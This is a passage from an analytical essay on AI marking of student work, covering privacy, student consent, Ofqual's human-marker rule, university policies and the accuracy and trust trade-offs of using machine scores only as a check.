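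The university's contract should specify where the supplier stores the essays, when it deletes them and whether it may train models on them. A lecturer who pastes essays into a personal chatbot account bypasses these terms. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, describes how tempting this is. If 50 students each write 1,500 words and receive 200 words of feedback, one lecturer has 85,000 words to read or write.

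Training a model on students' essays has a more lasting effect than marking them, because the supplier can delete the files but may not be able to remove their influence from the model. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports the regulator's announcement in October 2026 that ten large AI developers had improved their handling of personal data or promised to. According to Heaton, the promises included clearer explanations of how they train on personal information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. But the regulator accepted that the problem of removing someone's details from a trained model remained unsolved. A university therefore has to settle whether the supplier may train on the essays before sending them.

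Consent is a poor basis for compulsory marking, because students can't freely refuse if they need the mark to graduate. Their consent would be more meaningful if anyone who refused got a human mark just as quickly. Permission to train a model is easier to separate from marking, because the university can ask for it without affecting anyone's result.

Privacy can conflict with the right to appeal. To investigate a complaint, the university needs the essay, the prompt, the version of the model and its original output. If it deletes these after a month, it may not be able to explain the mark. The university could keep its own copy of these records until the deadline for complaints has passed, and require the supplier to delete the essay as soon as the mark is returned.

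### What students know and what they accept

Students can't contest a machine's role in their mark unless they know about it. Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking* advises universities to explain how they use AI and to keep a human in all decisions about marks that count. The University of Cambridge's *OpRaise Report* also calls for human authority, visibility and dialogue to remain part of assessment. A useful notice would tell students before they write the essay whether the machine sets the mark, contributes to it or only checks it, and how to get a person to review the mark.

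The evidence on what students accept is fairly thin. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found students often distrusted AI when it graded their work. Other studies found that many students considered AI tools unreliable, though nearly all of them used the tools, or that students missed a personal touch in AI feedback. Dickinson says students tend to be strongly opposed when surveys ask whether academics should use AI in marking, but he gives little weight to such questions because they don't specify the kind of marking or whether a person will be involved.

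A better survey would ask students to choose between a lecturer's mark after four weeks and a machine's mark after one week, with and without a guaranteed human re-mark. Researchers could also show some students the evidence on score compression to see whether it changes the minds of strong students, who have the most to lose from it. Even if most students supported machine marking, that wouldn't make the marks fair to the minority who lost out.

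Students may also rarely use a right to complain. Dickinson reports a survey by Public First for the Office for Students, England's university regulator, in which only 8% of students had heard of the OIA. The biggest barrier for 36% was doubt that complaining would make a difference, and a quarter feared consequences for their grades or relationships with staff. Re-marking on request, like rescoring in Texas, would miss many students who need it. A university could reach more of them by having a person re-mark every machine-marked fail before releasing results.

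## Why some institutions allow machine scoring only as a check

Students have no need to challenge a machine's mark if it never counts towards their result. England's school exams come close to this, because exam boards may use AI to check human marking but not to replace it.

### Ofqual's rule

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that it takes a precautionary approach to AI because bias, inaccuracy or unexplained marks could make results unfair.

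The first reason is that Ofqual describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, quotes this description in its 2023 notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, and applies the rule to work marked by schools and colleges as well as work it marks centrally. Read literally, the description also reserves the review of marking for people, so software can flag a doubtful mark, but a person has to decide whether to change it.

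Ofqual's 2024 paper does not count computer-based marking as AI if experts set the rules and the system can't adapt beyond them. A program that gives a mark for the word "oxygen" would presumably not count as AI. E-rater is harder to classify, because its developers choose the features but a regression on human marks can set the weights.

It is also unclear whether an exam board could average a human mark with a machine's. The ban covers AI as the sole marker, and Williamson extends it to AI as the primary marker. Ofqual has said that AI could "complement" human marking as well as check it, but Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is needed.

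In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* described AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In a working paper released at the same time, Williamson writes that Ofqual particularly supports work on quality assurance. She adds that large gaps between the AI's marks and an examiner's could also identify an examiner who needs more training.

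Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026, changing the emphasis but keeping the basic rule on marking. The Ofqual page introducing the update puts more emphasis than before on efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and says the regulator will keep its framework "proportionate". The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes the regulator's statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same". *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, from RM, a company that is adding AI marking to its exam software, says some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

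Ofqual's leaders have differed on whether the rule is permanent. In *Ofqual*, a Schools Week report, Booth quotes Jo Saxton, a former chief regulator, as saying that AI "cannot and will not replace humans". The 2024 paper was more open, saying that Ofqual would need more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker. The 2026 statement says only that AI isn't ready "for the moment".

### What universities allow

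Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so each university decides for itself how AI may be used in marking. The University of Reading's *AI in Assessment & Feedback* tells staff that "GenAI must not determine marks". Staff can use generative AI for limited help, such as making their comments clearer, but only after they have judged the work themselves. They must review everything it produces.

Reading also forbids staff to put students' work into generative AI tools. This probably restricts marking more than the first rule does, because a language model can't check a mark without being given the essay. Reading is therefore stricter than Ofqual, although Reading calls its approach to student data interim and asks staff to discuss riskier ideas before piloting them.

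Few universities are this specific. The Centre for AI in Education's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025), from Loughborough University, reviewed the public guidance that 16 UK universities gave their staff:

| Position on AI in marking and feedback | Universities |
|---|---|
| Effectively kept it out | 1 |
| Allowed some uses under conditions | 4 |
| Gave general principles without detailed rules | 8 |
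| Silent or ambiguous | 3 |

At 11 of the 16, a lecturer couldn't tell from the guidance whether software could check a set of marks for consistency. The four that allowed some uses set conditions such as human review, prior approval or limits on uploading work that identifies a student. A consistency check could meet these conditions, but the Centre's categories cover marking and feedback generally, which is too broad to show whether any of the four had approved one. The Centre warns that unclear guidance leads some staff to avoid useful help and others to take avoidable risks. It recommends that universities state what AI may do at each stage, for example that it may suggest wording for feedback but not assign grades.

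In June 2026, the student newspaper article *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) reported that Imperial College London had no enforceable rules on when staff could use AI in marking. On a compulsory software design module with about 230 students, a language model reviewed weekly coding exercises against a detailed rubric. A separate program turned its output into a mark that counted for a small part of the module. Code is easier to check than an essay, but Reading's policy would not allow this arrangement.

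### Australia's decision

Australia's education ministers took a stricter line on NAPLAN, the national school assessments, which have lower stakes for individual pupils. In January 2018 they ruled out automated marking of the NAPLAN writing test. The authority that runs the tests had supported automated marking after a trial in which scoring systems matched human markers. Perelman, the creator of the BABEL Generator, had criticised automated marking in a report for a teachers' union.

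NAPLAN results don't count towards a qualification, so fear of giving a pupil the wrong grade can't fully explain the decision. The decision is also an early example of a case where evidence that machine and human scores agreed didn't persuade the people who had to approve the system.

### Less evidence and cheaper mistakes

The usual practical argument for using machine scoring only as a check is that it needs less evidence than machine scoring alone, since the system only has to pick out human marks worth rechecking. The difference is especially large in England because exam boards rarely reuse questions. Williamson cites researchers who recommend testing an automated system on each new exam, since it may mark one question well and the next badly. People would first have to mark a sample of answers to the new questions, which the researchers accept would greatly reduce the savings. When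 the system is used only as a check, people already mark those answers as part of the normal process.

Institutions that use machine scoring only as a check still need evidence that the check is worth having. The models tested on Cambridge coursework could reliably catch only very large errors by human markers, unless the university paid for thousands of unnecessary second readings. Such a check might not help students much, though it would do them little harm.

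The other practical argument is that a machine's mistake leads to a second reading rather than a wrong mark. This is mostly true, as the GRE essays from mainland China showed. But the check can still treat students unequally if the machine flags one group's essays more often, because that group will probably have more of its marking errors corrected. Williamson recommends monitoring which groups a check affects most.

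Both arguments depend on how accurate machines are now. If a machine's errors became smaller than an examiner's and didn't fall more heavily on particular students, excluding its marks would harm students more than including them. Much of the research that Williamson cites used GPT-4 or models of a similar age, and GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model when she wrote. Ofqual's judgement that AI is nowhere near ready therefore needs regular retesting. Even with better models, an exam board would still need results for its own questions and students.

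### Judgement and responsibility

Williamson also gives a reason that would still apply if machine scoring were more accurate. She separates "reckoning", a kind of calculation, from "judgement", which involves deliberation. On the account she uses, academic judgement means thinking about the product of someone else's thinking. She concludes that no current AI system does this, however closely its marks match an examiner's.

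Few people object when a machine marks a multiple-choice test. Williamson explains that experts have already used their judgement to write the question and decide which answer is right, so marking only requires matching responses to that answer. With an essay, much of the judgement has to happen during marking, because nobody can list every good argument in advance.

A supporter of machine marking could reply that a trained engine contains the judgement of the people whose marks it learned from. Williamson accepts that their judgement enters indirectly. But those people never read the essay being marked, and they may never have seen an argument like the one it makes. Whether that matters when the mark is right depends on whether students are owed an expert reader or only an accurate result.

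Using machine scoring only as a check also makes it clear that the examiner is responsible for deciding the mark. Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, even if an employee formally passes it on. But an exam board could take responsibility for marks that a machine produced, as it already does for the work of thousands of examiners, so accountability doesn't by itself require a person to read every essay. It is a reason to limit the machine to checking mainly because an examiner who has read the essay can better explain the mark.

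Some philosophers think critics hold AI to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Williamson discusses, say that human decisions are about as opaque as those of neural networks.

Williamson sets out two replies. Maclure argues against comparing one person with one machine, because institutions have procedures to limit individual error. Examiners train together, agree on standards and have their marking monitored. Adams adds that shared social norms help people understand one another's decisions, even those nobody can fully explain.

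Maclure's reply is good for national exams, but an exam board could apply similar procedures to a machine, with seeded scripts, random human marking and appeals. The reply is also weaker for a university where one lecturer marks an essay and a colleague glances at a sample. If the case for human marking depends on the procedures around the marker, a university has to show that its own are good enough.

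### Keeping people who can mark

England's exams depend on a large workforce, which Saxton put at 70,000 markers for 15 million scripts in a single year. Many are teachers who mark for a few weeks in the summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with software would reduce this expertise and leave exam boards exposed if the software failed during marking.

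This argument gets stronger as machines improve, because a better machine would replace more people. But exam boards could pay teachers to train and mark in some other way, so it isn't a matter of principle. Williamson doubts that this would last, because a training scheme is easier to cut than marking that has to be done before results day. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it on this scale. New Zealand still hired experienced markers when a machine did the first round of marking.

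Dave Clements, a physicist at Imperial, has a similar worry about universities. He told Daka, without offering data, that professors who keep handing feedback to a language model will become worse at giving it. Using machine scoring only as a check would largely avoid this danger, because lecturers would still mark every essay before seeing the machine's score.

Markers also help to decide what counts as good work. Williamson describes marking in subject-based exams as drawing on the values of the discipline, and those values change. A system trained on marks from 2026 would apply 2026 standards to essays written in 2032. Retraining would help only if enough people were still marking to supply up-to-date examples.

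### Public trust

A qualification is useful to a student only if employers and universities trust it. Ofqual describes important exams as a social contract in which students expect trained people who understand the subject to mark their work. It wrote in Tes that AI's potential to erode trust deserves as much attention as its promise of efficiency.

Williamson uses the work of the assessment researcher Paul Newton to explain why people might accept an inconsistent examiner more readily than a consistent machine. Newton argues that the public tolerates random error better than bias. Exams exist partly to stop opportunities going to people with money or connections, and random error favours nobody. A machine that undermarked an unusual style every time could therefore damage trust more than examiners who made larger errors at random.

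This is a strong reason for caution, but it depends on what people believe, which can change. Students expect human marking largely because exam boards have always provided it. If a board told them two years before an exam that a machine would mark it, they might still object, but they could no longer say they had expected a human marker. Trust in human marking could also fall if more people knew how much a grade in English can depend on who marks the paper.

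Williamson points to the strong reactions when algorithms and teachers' assessments replaced exams during the pandemic. Those changes were sudden and removed exams that students had prepared for, so the reactions are only a rough guide to how people would respond to machine scoring of real exam answers. She also cites research in which attitudes to AI depended on the use and the risk. An exam board would need to ask people about its own proposal, and ask again after students had received their results.

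Another concern is what students lose when they know that nobody will read their work. Williamson quotes two measurement researchers, Bennett and Zhang, who ask how people would write for an audience that can't understand or react. The effect is unknown, but if it is large, making machine scoring more accurate wouldn't remove it.

### The case for a larger role

The strongest objection to using machines only as a check is that most of the inconsistency in human marking remains. Suppose a lecturer's marks have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks, and a machine's have unrelated random errors with a standard deviation of 4. If the two marks differ by more than 10, a second person marks the essay and the university averages the two human marks. About 12% of essays would get a second reading.

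| How the university sets the mark | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One person | 5.0 |
| One person, checked by the machine | 4.4 |
| Machine alone | 4.0 |
| Average of two people | 3.5 |
| Average of one person and the machine | 3.2 |

The check removes only about an eighth of the typical error. Averaging the machine's mark with the lecturer's on every essay would remove more than a third, and the university wouldn't have to pay for any second readings. On these assumptions, a university that insisted on using the machine only as a check would knowingly give its students less accurate marks.

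The table's weak point is its assumption that the machine's errors are random. If the machine compresses marks, it might give 64 to an essay that deserved 74. Averaging that with a correct human mark gives 69, and the essay loses its First. If the machine were used only as a check, the human mark would stand. The table therefore makes a good case for averaging only once a university has shown that its machine doesn't compress marks.

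The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes a broader version of the objection. The association, whose members include technology providers, says that double marking and moderation exist because people are inconsistent. It argues that the test should be whether AI makes assessment better, not whether AI is perfect. That is the right test, provided that the institution measures the quality of assessment both with and without AI. The association's example is less persuasive. It cites a project with more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of responses, but that figure means little without the mark scale and the share of responses that received the most common mark.

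Robert Chatley, who runs the marking experiment at Imperial, says that a language model was often more consistent than human markers. He compared its output with human feedback from previous years and found that, where the two differed greatly, the human marker had usually missed something. He was judging his own system, and it is easier to determine whether code follows a design principle than whether an argument is convincing. Still, his experience suggests that human error can cause a large disagreement.

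Using machine scoring only as a check also loses most of its speed advantage, because a person still has to mark everything. Chatley's students got feedback within three working days, and automated marking helped New Zealand release results weeks earlier. For a student who needs to pass before moving on, faster results could matter more than a small improvement in accuracy. Clements blames the pressure to automate on workloads that leave staff too little time to mark properly, so a university could also speed up marking by employing more people.

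New Zealand judged that it had enough evidence to let a machine mark most scripts alone on one short, tightly defined test. An English exam board with the same evidence for a similar test would still break Ofqual's rules by doing the same, because those rules require a human marker. This is a serious weakness in a blanket rule, especially as Williamson herself says that the case for AI marking has to be made separately for each qualification. Ofqual could address it by approving exceptions case by case, and it said in its 2024 paper that it may amend its rules.

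In the meantime, using machine scoring as a check can produce the evidence that both sides lack. Williamson notes that having people review every AI mark would save no effort but would yield very useful data for research. If examiners marked without seeing the machine's marks, an exam board could identify each summer which students the machine would have graded differently. Senior examiners could then re-mark those scripts blind to find out whether the examiner or the machine had been right.
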